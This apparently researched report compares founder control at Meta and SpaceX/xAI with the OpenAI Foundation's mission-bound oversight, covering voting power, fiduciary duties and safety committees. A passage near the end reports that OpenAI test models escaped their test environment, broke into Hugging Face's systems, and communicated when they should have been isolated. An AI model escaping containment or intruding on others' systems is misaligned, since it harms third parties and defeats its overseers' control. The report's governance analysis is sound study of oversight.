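# Founder-controlled companies versus mission-bound structures as governance for frontier AI

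## Who controls a company and why it matters for frontier AI

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before each release, someone at the company has to decide how long to test the model, which dangerous abilities to test for, and whether to release it if the results are worrying. Waiting costs money and may let a rival get ahead. These decisions can therefore depend on who has final authority in the company, and the leading developers assign that authority differently.

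Meta and xAI, which is now part of the rocket company SpaceX, are under founder control: at each, one founder holds enough votes to decide most shareholder matters. OpenAI and Anthropic have mission-bound structures, in which a body without ordinary financial interests has legal power to keep the company to a stated purpose. This body is a nonprofit foundation at OpenAI and a trust at Anthropic. Since Anthropic's share offering in November 2026, however, its founders have also held a share that carries a narrow majority of the general vote.

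### Shareholders, directors and executives

Companies divide authority among shareholders, who supply capital and hold votes; directors, who sit on the board; and executives, who run the business. The details depend on the state where a company is incorporated. For Meta and Anthropic that is Delaware, which has a specialist business court, the Court of Chancery.

The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter places the business of every corporation under the direction of its board, unless the company's charter (its founding document) provides otherwise. In practice, the board sets long-term strategy and hires and fires the executives, according to the state's official guide, *The Delaware Way*. Shareholders elect the directors, and some major transactions need the consent of both shareholders and the board.

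The board can dismiss the chief executive. Holders of a majority of the votes can remove a director at any time without giving a reason, but the Delaware Code makes exceptions. If directors serve staggered terms, shareholders can normally remove them early only for cause. If the charter gives one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. A company can therefore let a body that owns almost none of its stock choose most of its board, and the other shareholders cannot remove those directors without cause.

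A founder who is chief executive and holds most of the shareholder votes controls the board that oversees them. The board may dismiss the founder as chief executive, but the founder can then use those votes to replace the board.

None of these rules gives shareholders a vote on whether to release a model. That is a business decision for the board, which will normally leave it to the executives unless it has reserved the matter for itself. Someone whose only power is to elect directors can influence a release only indirectly, by choosing directors and hoping they will learn of the problem in time and be willing to instruct or replace the chief executive. Elections are usually held once a year, while a launch may be days away. Directors also owe their duties to the company and all its shareholders, so they need not do what the people who elected them want.

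The power to elect directors still gives considerable influence over a company, because executives know who can dismiss them. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture investors buy board seats along with their shares in a start-up, and through the board influence the hiring and firing of managers, the budget and any sale of the company. A founder who is both chief executive and majority shareholder has this indirect power and also runs the company directly, while a trust or foundation that only appoints directors has just the indirect power.

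A board can narrow the gap by creating a committee. Delaware law lets a committee exercise nearly all of the board's authority, which could include holding back a model. Fan and Nguyen propose a law that would require AI start-ups to have a safety committee. But a majority of the board ordinarily decides whether a committee exists and who sits on it, so the committee can use its authority only as long as that majority supports it.

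Voting power does not automatically give a founder the right to make particular decisions, either. In *Wagner v. BRP Group, Inc.* (2024), the Delaware Court of Chancery struck down an agreement that required a company to get its founder's written approval for any significant decision about a senior officer, because it took away a power that the law gives to the board. The Delaware Code now allows a company to make contracts with its shareholders even if they limit the board's legal powers, so a court might uphold such a veto today. This is uncertain because the court in *Wagner* also relied on separate provisions about officers.

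### Dual-class shares and controlled companies

Most founders sell the bulk of their company to raise capital. Those who keep control often do it with dual-class shares, which are two or more kinds of share with different numbers of votes. Meta's publicly traded Class A shares have one vote each, and the Class B shares, which only insiders hold, have ten. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Vice Chancellor Laster (2024) recorded that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, held 13.6% of the equity, enough for "hard majority control".

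If a founder owns a fraction *f* of all shares, each with *k* votes, and everyone else holds one-vote shares, the founder has *kf* / (*kf* + 1 − *f*) of the votes. This is a majority when *f* exceeds 1/(*k* + 1). With ten-vote shares, the threshold is one eleventh, or about 9% of the equity. A founder with 13.6% of the equity would have roughly 61% of the votes, enough to decide every ordinary shareholder vote, while bearing less than a seventh of any fall in the company's value.

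Stock exchanges call a company "controlled" when an individual, a group or another company holds more than 50% of the voting power for the election of directors, according to Morrison & Foerster's *EGC Corporate Governance Practices* (2018). On Nasdaq, a controlled company need not have a majority of independent directors or an independent compensation committee, as Perkins Coie's *Public Company Handbook* explains. These exemptions are optional, and a company that relies on them must disclose that it does.

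Delaware's definition of a controlling stockholder is wider. It includes anyone with the right to choose a majority of the board, and anyone with at least a third of the votes who also has managerial authority and, in effect, the power of a majority owner. The Delaware Code provides for approval by disinterested directors or shareholders, or a test of fairness, when a controller does a deal with the company or takes a benefit that other shareholders do not share. These rules would cover a founder who sells a private business to the company, but not one who rushes out a dangerous model and enriches all the shareholders alike by doing so.

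### What directors owe, and how far courts check

Directors have fiduciary duties, the legal obligations of people who manage what belongs to others. The duty of loyalty forbids them from putting their own interests ahead of the company's. It also forbids them from breaking the law for profit and requires them to make a good-faith effort to see that the company follows the rules that apply to it. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they make decisions.

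Delaware courts enforce these duties leniently. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors acted properly, and it will let their decision stand, even if it turned out badly, as long as they had no conflicting interest and acted in good faith and with due care. Directors breach the duty of care only if they are grossly negligent, and a company's charter may exempt them from damages even then. *Back to Basics* (Will, 2026), a speech by a sitting judge of the Court of Chancery, gives three reasons: judges are not businesspeople, they see a decision only after it has gone wrong, and directors who feared a lawsuit over every failure would stop taking risks. Courts therefore examine how a board reached its decision and leave the merits to the board.

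Because of this deference, a court is unlikely to rule against a board for delaying a model by six months on the view that an accident would ruin the company, or for releasing it after reading the test results and judging the risk acceptable.

The duties are also owed only to a limited set of people. In an ordinary company, as Will puts it, the interests of employees, customers or the public "can be a means, but not an end". In the suit against Zuckerberg and Meta's other directors, a shareholder challenged this limit. He argued that because most investors own a slice of the whole economy, directors should have to avoid profits that come at the economy's expense. He alleged that Meta had put user engagement ahead of user safety. Laster dismissed the case because directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one company. In the judge's view, the plaintiff was describing externalities,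 which are costs, such as pollution, that a business imposes on others without paying for them. The judge pointed to regulation and taxes as remedies, and added that a company could write different duties into its charter.

Severe AI accidents would be very large externalities, because most of the victims would own no shares in the developer. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, conclude that ordinary companies are poorly suited to restraining themselves. They argue that managers have legal room to act cautiously, but that legal and informal norms push them towards profit.

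### The public benefit corporation

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). Delaware created this form in 2013 for businesses that want a purpose beyond profit. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, the charter must name one or more specific public benefits, and the directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefits. The statute sets no order of priority among them.

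Directors owe no duty to the outside beneficiaries as such, so a member of the public harmed by an unsafe model could not sue them for failing to meet the balancing requirement. Only shareholders can, and they must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares. In a listed company, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Plaintiffs would need $10 billion of stock to sue in an unlisted PBC worth $500 billion. Anthropic's listing lowered its threshold to $2 million, which many institutions and some individuals could meet.

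Even if plaintiffs clear that hurdle, the statute treats directors as having satisfied their duties if their decision was informed, they had no conflicting interest in it, and it was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Unless the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty if the directors had no conflict of interest. A company can therefore shield its directors from damages even when a court finds against them.

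Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, point out that the first written ruling on PBC directors' duties came only in July 2026, thirteen years after the form began. MPower, a PBC that lends to international students, was short of cash and accepted a rescue from two of its lenders that would raise their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Shareholders with almost 30% of the stock sued. Vice Chancellor Cook (2026), in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P*, dismissed their claims. The plaintiffs had conceded that the directors who approved the deal were disinterested. They challenged only the search for better offers and made no complaint about the mission. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, describe the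 protection that defeated the claims as a business judgment rule in statutory form.

One financing dispute cannot show how a court would treat a claim that an AI developer had abandoned safety. The long absence of lawsuits before it is also hard to interpret, since it could mean that companies were well run or that suing them was hopeless. Still, the incentives to sue are weak, because a shareholder who wins a case about public benefit gains little personally, and the people who would gain most have no standing to sue.

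The same ruling did strengthen the position of directors who want to be cautious. When an ordinary Delaware company sells control, its board must seek the best price reasonably available. Cook held that a PBC's board has no such obligation and must weigh the other interests too. PBC status thus gives a board more freedom to forgo money but does little to make it do so. Will defends ordinary companies' focus on shareholders by arguing that a board that can justify any decision by citing some competing interest is accountable to nobody, and this argument applies to PBCs. Their reporting duty does not solve the problem. A PBC must give shareholders a statement on its progress at least every two years, but the board picks its own objectives and measures, and the statement need not be public unless the charter or bylaws require it.

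### Four tests for a check on the company

Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, told the Associated Press for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that such commitments are really tested when public benefit becomes costly. When caution is expensive or slow, who can insist on it, and who can overrule them? McDonnell and Rozenshtein argue that statements of purpose matter less than the power to make decisions and to choose who makes them. Four tests follow from this, and they apply to founders as much as to mission guardians, the nonprofit directors or trustees responsible for protecting a company's purpose.

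1. Who holds the power? The answer has to name a particular power, since the right to elect directors, to dismiss a chief executive and to stop a release may lie with different people.
2. Are they independent? Salaries, shares, friendships and gratitude can all tie a guardian to the people under review. Legal definitions catch only some of this. In Delaware, the fact that an interested party nominated or elected a director is not, of itself, evidence against that director's disinterest.
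3. Can they use the power in practice? They need information, time and the nerve to act, and staff and investors who will go along with the result. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and took him back within a week.
4. Who can remove them? Guardians whom investors can replace may give way to investors. Guardians whom nobody can replace may drift from the mission or misjudge it, and there is then no one to correct them.

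A founder with a majority of the votes has the power to control the company and can use it in practice. He also has a large financial stake, and the other shareholders cannot vote him out, whether he is delaying a model's release or rushing it.

Several kinds of evidence bear on these points, and each has limits. Charters and securities filings show who holds which powers, but not whether those people will use them. Theoretical and legal arguments identify the incentives a structure creates. They are weaker on the size of the effect, and sometimes on its direction, because freedom from shareholders can make a company more patient or more reckless. Statistical studies of founder-controlled and foundation-owned companies have large samples, but mostly cover other industries and financial results. Founders also choose their structures, so a difference may reflect the founder rather than the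 structure. Case histories show how people use power under pressure, but only in the few disputes that became public. Comparisons of AI developers' safety frameworks, their published policies on testing for dangerous capabilities and responding to them, cover the relevant companies and conduct. However, there are too few developers to separate the effect of ownership from that of size, age or staff beliefs. Studies of industries already under safety regulation can measure actual harm, but inspectors in those industries have long experience of what goes wrong. The texts of AI laws show which decisions are left to companies, and whoever controls a company can influence only those decisions.

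## Founder control in the filings of Meta and SpaceX

Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must disclose who holds their votes. Meta's filings show that Mark Zuckerberg controls the company while owning less than a seventh of its stock. Elon Musk owns a much larger part of SpaceX, the parent of xAI, and SpaceX's charter also gives him a protection from dismissal that Zuckerberg lacks.

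### Zuckerberg's majority at Meta

Zuckerberg held 341.8 million Class B shares on April 1, 2026, or 99.8% of the class, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), which is sent to shareholders before their annual meeting. That was about 13.5% of all the company's stock, based on the share counts in Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report. By Meta's own figure, he had 60.8% of the votes, because each Class B share carries ten votes and nearly all other shares carry one.

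This majority has a wide margin. Zuckerberg needs one eleventh of the stock, about 231 million shares, to keep control, so he could sell nearly a third of his holding, provided the buyers received one-vote shares. Alternatively, Meta could issue about 1.2 billion new one-vote shares, more than half the number of such shares it has now, before he lost his majority.

Zuckerberg's share of the votes cast is higher than his share of all votes, because some other shareholders do not take part. The attendance Meta (2026) reported for its annual meeting in May implies that he held about 66% of the votes present. A proposal he opposed would have received only about 34%, even if every other shareholder there had supported it.

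Shareholders brought ten proposals to that meeting, and the board opposed them all. One concerned the dual-class structure, which the board defended as a way for directors and managers to focus on the long term. Another asked Meta to publish voting results separately for each class of share. Without such figures, outsiders have to estimate how shareholders other than Zuckerberg voted. Supporters of a 2025 proposal about hate on Meta's platforms calculated that it had won more than 46% of the votes not cast by Zuckerberg. Their estimate appears in *Meta SEC Filing* (2026), hosted by ICCR, a coalition of religious and other investors.

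All twelve of Meta's directors serve one-year terms that Zuckerberg's votes alone can renew or end. Eleven of the twelve people nominated in 2026 still met the stock exchange's test of independence, which concerns a director's ties to the company. Only independent directors sit on the committee that handles pay and nominations, and in 2025 the board set up a risk and strategy committee.

### Musk's votes at SpaceX

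SpaceX acquired xAI, which makes the Grok models, on February 2, 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). xAI had bought the social network X the year before. SpaceX listed its shares on Nasdaq in June. Like Meta, it has Class A shares with one vote each and Class B shares with ten. According to InvestingLive (2026), a financial news site, the company's first public filing in May showed that Musk had 12.3% of the Class A shares, 93.6% of the Class B shares and 85.1% of the combined vote.

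SpaceX's later prospectus, *S-1/A#2* (2026), put Musk's share after the listing at 82.4%, or 82.3% if the banks selling the stock used their option to buy more. The second figure applies because the banks used the option in full (SpaceX, 2026). Most of the apparent fall from 85.1% comes from a change in method, because the earlier figure includes 350 million shares that Musk could obtain by exercising options. Calculated that way, his share after the offering was 84.4%.

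Musk can also vote 1.3 billion restricted Class B shares that he has not yet earned and will keep only if he meets performance and other conditions. Without them he would still have about 78% of the votes, so his control does not depend on meeting those conditions.

Musk owns roughly 46% of SpaceX's stock, counting the restricted shares, so he bears a much larger part of any fall in his company's value than Zuckerberg does at Meta. This gives him a stronger financial reason to avoid a disaster that would ruin the company, but he also gets a larger share of the gains from moving fast.

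SpaceX's Class B shareholders also have the right, regardless of their shares' ten-to-one weighting, to elect 51% of the directors in a separate vote. Rounded up, that is five of the current eight. All shareholders vote together on the other three, and Musk's overall majority decides those elections too. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, objected to the separate Class B vote in a letter to the company. CII (2026) pointed out that the right lasts as long as a single Class B share remains outstanding.

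The right would matter if Musk sold most of his stock. Class B shares generally become Class A shares when their owner sells them, and people other than Musk hold about 477 million Class B shares. If they kept those shares, Musk could keep slightly more than 477 million of his own, sell the rest, and still choose most of the board with less than 4% of the company's equity. Under the ten-vote rule alone he would need about 12%, because the other Class B holders would also have ten votes a share. Anthropic also used special share classes in its November offering. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) counted five classes, only one of which was for sale.

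### Who can dismiss the founder

A board can normally dismiss the chief executive, even one who controls the company, but SpaceX's charter removes that power. Only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, and he holds about 90% of them. Fortune (2026) reported that a group of investment-fund overseers protested before the listing that he could lose his job only by voting against himself.

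The Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* reports that Lucian Bebchuk, a corporate governance specialist at Harvard Law School, called the provision uncommon. Directors can usually at least act first. If Meta's board dismissed Zuckerberg over a dangerous release, he would have to replace the directors to get his job back, and the dispute would probably become public. SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss Musk in this way because the charter protects his positions. The charter does not reserve each business decision to him, so in principle the board could still vote to hold back a model. But holders of enough votes can act by written consent, without a meeting or prior notice, so Musk could remove the directors who had voted against him almost immediately.

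Founders who hold a majority of the votes need not run the company themselves. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, together hold most of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, but neither is its chief executive. *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play* (Tian, 2026) compares their voting power with Musk's and credits them with using it to fund bets that took a decade to pay off. At Meta and SpaceX, the person who makes the decisions about AI models also controls the votes, while at Alphabet a hired chief executive makes those decisions and the founders have the votes to replace the board that oversees him.

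### What controlled-company status removes

SpaceX qualifies as a controlled company and told investors that it would use some of the exemptions from Nasdaq's rules on board independence. The effect is modest for now, because the board classed five of its eight members as independent. That gives it the majority the rules would otherwise require, though SpaceX does not have to maintain it.

The exemption already affects the committee that sets executives' pay and recommends directors. The board did not class one of its three members, the investor Antonio Gracias, as independent. He has been a SpaceX director since 2010 and spent fourteen years on the board of Tesla, Musk's car company. Some of the directors whom the board did class as independent have similar ties. Ira Ehrenpreis, who chairs the committee, is also a Tesla director.

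SpaceX's prospectus provides for only two board committees, one for audit and one for pay and nominations, and leaves executives to manage risk directly. The board can create other committees. Nasdaq's ordinary rules would not have required SpaceX to have one for AI safety.

### What Texas incorporation removes

SpaceX is a Texas corporation, so the Delaware law that governs Meta does not apply to it. Texas allows a listed company to strictly limit what its shareholders can do, and SpaceX adopted several such limits when it went public.

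One limit at SpaceX is on derivative suits, in which shareholders sue directors or officers on the company's behalf. The plaintiffs must together own at least 3% of the stock, worth about $53 billion at the offering price. Besides Musk, the only holder the prospectus lists above that level is the group of funds run by Gracias, who would be among the defendants in many such cases. Other shareholders could pool their stock, but they would need a very large group. Shareholders in a listed Delaware PBC need only $2 million of stock to sue over its duty to balance profit with public benefit.

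Texas law presumes that directors and officers acted in good faith, on an informed basis and in the company's interests. Plaintiffs who meet the threshold must then rebut at least one of these presumptions and also prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's legal powers. Proving that a decision to release a model was grossly negligent would not be enough.

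The same standard protects a director or officer with a personal interest in a deal. Under Delaware law, such a deal would need independent approval or have to pass a test of fairness. The difference could soon matter because Musk also runs Tesla. SpaceX has formed a special committee of directors to consider merging the two companies, according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*. Texas law lets a company ask a court at the outset to rule that such a committee is independent, and anyone challenging the ruling later needs new facts.

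SpaceX has also made it very hard for shareholders to put proposals to a vote, except to nominate directors. For any other proposal, they must own 3% of the voting shares for at least six months and solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. Shareholders other than Musk hold less than 18% of the votes in total, so nobody can meet the second condition without soliciting him. The ten proposals that Meta's shareholders brought in 2026 could not pass without Zuckerberg, but they obliged the board to respond publicly on subjects including its use of data to train AI, and SpaceX's shareholders have largely lost this way of getting a public response.

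SpaceX's bylaws send shareholder disputes to the Texas Business Court and forbid jury trials and class actions, in which many investors sue together. If a court refuses to send a case there, the case goes to private arbitration. These rules cover even claims under federal securities law, and the company admits that its legal position is untested. Lawyers who spoke to Law360 for *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* were sure that someone would challenge the rules in court, and said the company could end up facing an impractical number of separate arbitrations.

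The loss matters less for AI safety than this list suggests, because Delaware courts would also rarely overturn an informed decision to release a model. Texas law makes a larger difference to shareholders who object to a conflict of interest or gross carelessness. It also means a company has to explain itself on fewer occasions.

### xAI's former benefit status

xAI once had a legal commitment to a purpose beyond profit. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, traced its history through its corporate records. xAI began in Nevada in March 2023 as an ordinary company. The next month it became a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the PBC, with the stated purpose of having a material positive impact on society and the environment. In May 2024 it ended that status without announcing the change.

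Later that year xAI joined the litigation against OpenAI. It continued to describe itself in court as a Nevada benefit corporation as late as May 2025, a year after it had dropped that status. The change became widely known only that August, when a legal advocacy group and CNBC reported it.

xAI's case shows that benefit status can achieve little by itself. The company adopted the status within weeks of its founding and gave it up about thirteen months later, and no outside body with a duty to protect the purpose stopped it. SpaceX's prospectus now describes a goal of making AI "a force for human flourishing", but no trust or foundation can hold the company to it.

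### Checks that remain

Securities law has the clearest record of any outside check on Musk. In 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission accused him of misleading investors with posts about taking Tesla private. He settled without admitting or denying the claims, paid $20 million and gave up Tesla's chairmanship for three years. In March 2026 a jury found that two of his statements about his purchase of Twitter had also violated securities law, and he is contesting the resulting judgment.

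A regulator could therefore force a founder out of a position when shareholders could not. But securities law deals with false and misleading statements, so while it could be used against a developer that lied to investors about its safety tests, it would not stop a developer from releasing a model after admitting that its tests were weak.

Lenders can set conditions on their money, and SpaceX's loan agreements already restrict dividends. SpaceX owed $20 billion on a short-term loan due in September 2027, but it expected to have about $90 billion in cash after the offering, so its lenders were not in a strong position to demand more. AI spending may change that. In the first three months of 2026, SpaceX's AI business lost about $2.5 billion from operations and spent $7.7 billion on data centers and other capital projects. If spending continues to rise, the company may have to return to investors,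 who could ask for concessions. Meta, which made an operating profit of $83 billion in 2025, is less exposed to this pressure. Lenders to either company mainly want to be repaid, and they would press for caution only if they thought an accident threatened repayment.

The founders' personal debts give lenders little influence. Zuckerberg has pledged 12 million Class B shares, about 3.5% of his holding, as security for loans, and he would keep his voting majority even if he lost all of them. Musk has pledged a small number of Class A shares. He has a good reason not to pledge his Class B shares, because doing so would generally convert them into one-vote shares.

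A founder's voting control cannot stop employees from leaving. This may be the fastest check on a founder, since building a frontier model requires people whom rivals are eager to hire. However, both companies pay their senior people largely in stock, and at Meta these awards depend on continued service, so an executive who resigns over safety may forfeit a lot of money. Resignations also remove the people most likely to object the next time.

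SpaceX's charter provides for founder control to continue after the founder leaves or dies. Class B shares keep their ten votes each when they pass to family members, to certain trusts and companies, or to others under some kinds of estate planning. The charter sets no expiry date for the extra votes. If Musk died, his heirs could inherit the power to choose most of the board of a frontier AI developer, and the other shareholders would have no say in whether the heirs were fit to use it.

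## The OpenAI Foundation's legal powers over OpenAI

No founder has voting control at OpenAI. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that Sam Altman, a co-founder and the chief executive, took no equity when the company restructured in October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation, the original nonprofit, controls the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC, and has the power to choose its directors.

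The attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it is based, agreed not to oppose the restructuring after OpenAI accepted a list of conditions. Most of what outsiders know about the Foundation's powers comes from those conditions.

### Control through the Class N shares

The Foundation holds OpenAI's Class N stock. Under its memorandum of understanding with the California Department of Justice (2025), the Foundation's board alone can appoint the PBC's directors for as long as the Foundation keeps this stock. The board can also remove them, and OpenAI's *Our structure* confirms that it can do so at any time.

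Shareholders also have a limited power to remove directors, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group of lawyers and a former OpenAI employee who had opposed the original plan. The PBC's charter allows removal by a two-thirds vote, but shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes follow ownership, removing a director without the Foundation's votes when the restructuring closed would have required about nine-tenths of the remaining stock, including Microsoft's. The Foundation would choose the replacement.

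The main powers are divided as follows.

| Decision | Who can make it |
|---|---|
| Appoint a PBC director | The Foundation's board |
| Remove a PBC director | The Foundation's board, or two-thirds of shareholder votes within the yearly limit |
| Dismiss the chief executive | The PBC's board |
| Halt a model's release | The PBC's board and executives, or the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee |
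| Change the PBC's mission, or sell the company or its main assets | The PBC, with the Foundation's written approval |
| Give up the Class N shares | The Foundation's board |

The Foundation also has a large financial interest. At closing it owned 26% of OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion, while Microsoft owned roughly 27% and employees and other investors had the remaining 47%. The Foundation also holds a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years. If OpenAI Group issued no new shares, a tenfold rise would value the company at about $5 trillion.

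OpenAI says the warrant ties the Foundation's resources to the company's growth. Not For Private Gain objects that it gives the nonprofit a reason to favor speed when the public might need caution. The temptation is weaker because any gain would go to the charity and not to its directors personally. But directors with large plans for the charity's money may still feel it.

### How the Safety and Security Committee can stop a model

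The Safety and Security Committee is a committee of the Foundation's board. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is not allowed to sit on the PBC's board. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026. Like Kolter, he does not sit on the PBC's board. All the other Foundation directors sit on both boards, so any other committee member is also a PBC director.

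The committee first has to learn about a problem. Kolter can attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees, and he receives any safety information that the PBC's directors receive. These rights help only if executives keep the PBC's board informed. The Foundation is also entitled to reasonable access to OpenAI's research, models and employees at no charge, and its board decides what is reasonable if the two sides disagree. The committee can therefore investigate for itself if it knows where to look.

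The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee reviews how OpenAI manages safety and security, both while developing models and when releasing them. If it is not satisfied, it can require changes or halt a release, even when the model falls within the company's own risk thresholds. The California memorandum requires a contract between the Foundation and the PBC that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. If executives ignored the committee, the Foundation could presumably sue under that contract, and its board could replace the PBC's directors.

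When Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed OpenAI's compliance in September, OpenAI had not published this contract or the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. Outsiders therefore do not know exactly what "safety and security" covers. It clearly includes the release of a model that could help people build weapons, but it may not include lobbying against a safety law or a commercial deal that commits OpenAI to a launch date.

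### The rule that directors consider only the mission

Directors of a public benefit corporation normally have to balance its public benefit against shareholders' financial interests. On safety and security matters, OpenAI Group's charter instead requires directors to consider only the mission and disregard those interests, according to the memorandum with the California Department of Justice.

The rule removes one reason for releasing a dangerous model, but directors could still find others in OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) benefits all of humanity. A director could sincerely believe that humanity will benefit from having a model sooner, or that OpenAI must stay ahead of less careful rivals. A court would struggle to distinguish either belief from a commercial motive.

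It is also unclear who would sue, since most of OpenAI's shareholders are the investors whose interests the rule excludes. The Foundation owns a large stake and has a duty to the mission, but most of its directors also sit on OpenAI's board, so they would have to sue themselves.

### What the attorneys general can enforce

The attorneys general partly fill this gap. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that operate or hold assets in the state. OpenAI is therefore answerable for its mission to public officials as well as to shareholders, unlike an ordinary PBC.

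The California memorandum also contains specific promises, and disputes over them go to a court in San Francisco. A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent. The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, which is more than Delaware law requires of a PBC. Senior executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office each quarter. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission or a significant reduction in the rights of the Class N shares. It must pay for any experts the attorney general hires to review these changes.

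An attorney general who objected after receiving notice would have to go to court, because the notice requirement does not include a veto. The memorandum also does not let the attorney general order OpenAI to withdraw a model. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could in principle intervene if the committee let a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons. But they would first have to learn about it, and unless a judge granted an emergency order, the model would probably be in use long before the case ended. Both parties can agree in writing to end the memorandum, so a future attorney general could release OpenAI from it.

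In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company's lack of safeguards had led to a hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). OpenAI had disclosed in July that models it was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The state began a formal investigation and served a subpoena in September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

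### Two boards with nearly the same members

On paper, the Foundation easily passes the first of the four tests, who holds the power, but it does much worse on independence. The *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy website, counts eleven Foundation directors, and only Kolter and Christiano are not also on the PBC's board. Altman sits on both boards, and Bret Taylor chairs both. In practice, nine of the eleven people with the power to replace the PBC's directors would be deciding whether to replace themselves. If all eleven voted, Kolter and Christiano would need votes from four of those nine for a majority.

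The memorandum requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training on the duties they owe to each. Outside lawyers and the PBC's chief compliance officer provide the training.

Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez, head of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the financial company BNY, would join both boards. Not For Private Gain points out that both companies are OpenAI customers. The *OpenAI Report Card* cites trial documents about OpenAI's $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, and says that Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, own shares in Cerebras. The PBC's board decides for itself whether a director's outside interests compromise their independence.

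OpenAI defends the overlap between the boards as a way "to avoid fragmented governance" and to keep the mission and commercial success moving together. The argument has some merit, because directors who approve budgets and product plans know what a delay will cost and which of the executives' claims to doubt. Two separate boards might also fight. The Foundation would have the legal power to win, since it can replace the PBC's directors, but OpenAI could lose the staff and investors it depends on, as nearly happened after the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in 2023.

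However, the argument from knowledge does not require so much overlap. Kolter and Christiano attend the PBC's board meetings as non-voting observers, and more Foundation directors could do the same. The argument from deadlock is stronger, but it applies to any independent check, because independent overseers are useful only if they sometimes disagree with the company.

### Whether the guardians can act, and who can remove them

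Kolter testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that nobody had pushed back. This is evidence against the claim by Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence of it ever imposing its values on the business. But OpenAI has not explained when or why the committee asked for the delays. The lack of resistance could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has not yet asked for anything very expensive.

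The Hugging Face incident shows a limit of the power to halt releases, because the models did the damage while OpenAI was still testing them. In May, two months before the hack became public, OpenAI employees had noticed that agents were communicating with each other when they should have been isolated. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee. OpenAI has since said the committee will oversee the company's investigation.

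Part-time directors are unlikely to find such problems without help. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC, although the Foundation had hired people to make grants. Taylor testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The Foundation can fix any staff shortage by requiring the PBC to provide the people the Foundation reasonably needs.

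Christiano's appointment probably makes the committee more willing to object. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He advises a US government center that evaluates AI models, where he has to recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI.

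Investors cannot remove the Foundation's directors. Fried and Reiter's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* describes the directors as self-appointed and contrasts them with Anthropic's trustees, whose trust a large majority of shareholders can end. The Foundation's arrangement protects the committee from investors angry about a delay, but it also means the public has to rely on the attorneys general and the courts to correct directors who neglect the mission or pursue it badly.

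### The capped-profit structure it replaced

From 2019 to 2025, the nonprofit controlled a for-profit subsidiary with a fixed cap on investors' profits, and any profits above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit managed the subsidiary directly, and the mission took priority over profit in every decision. OpenAI also reserved artificial general intelligence for the nonprofit to govern and excluded it from Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology.

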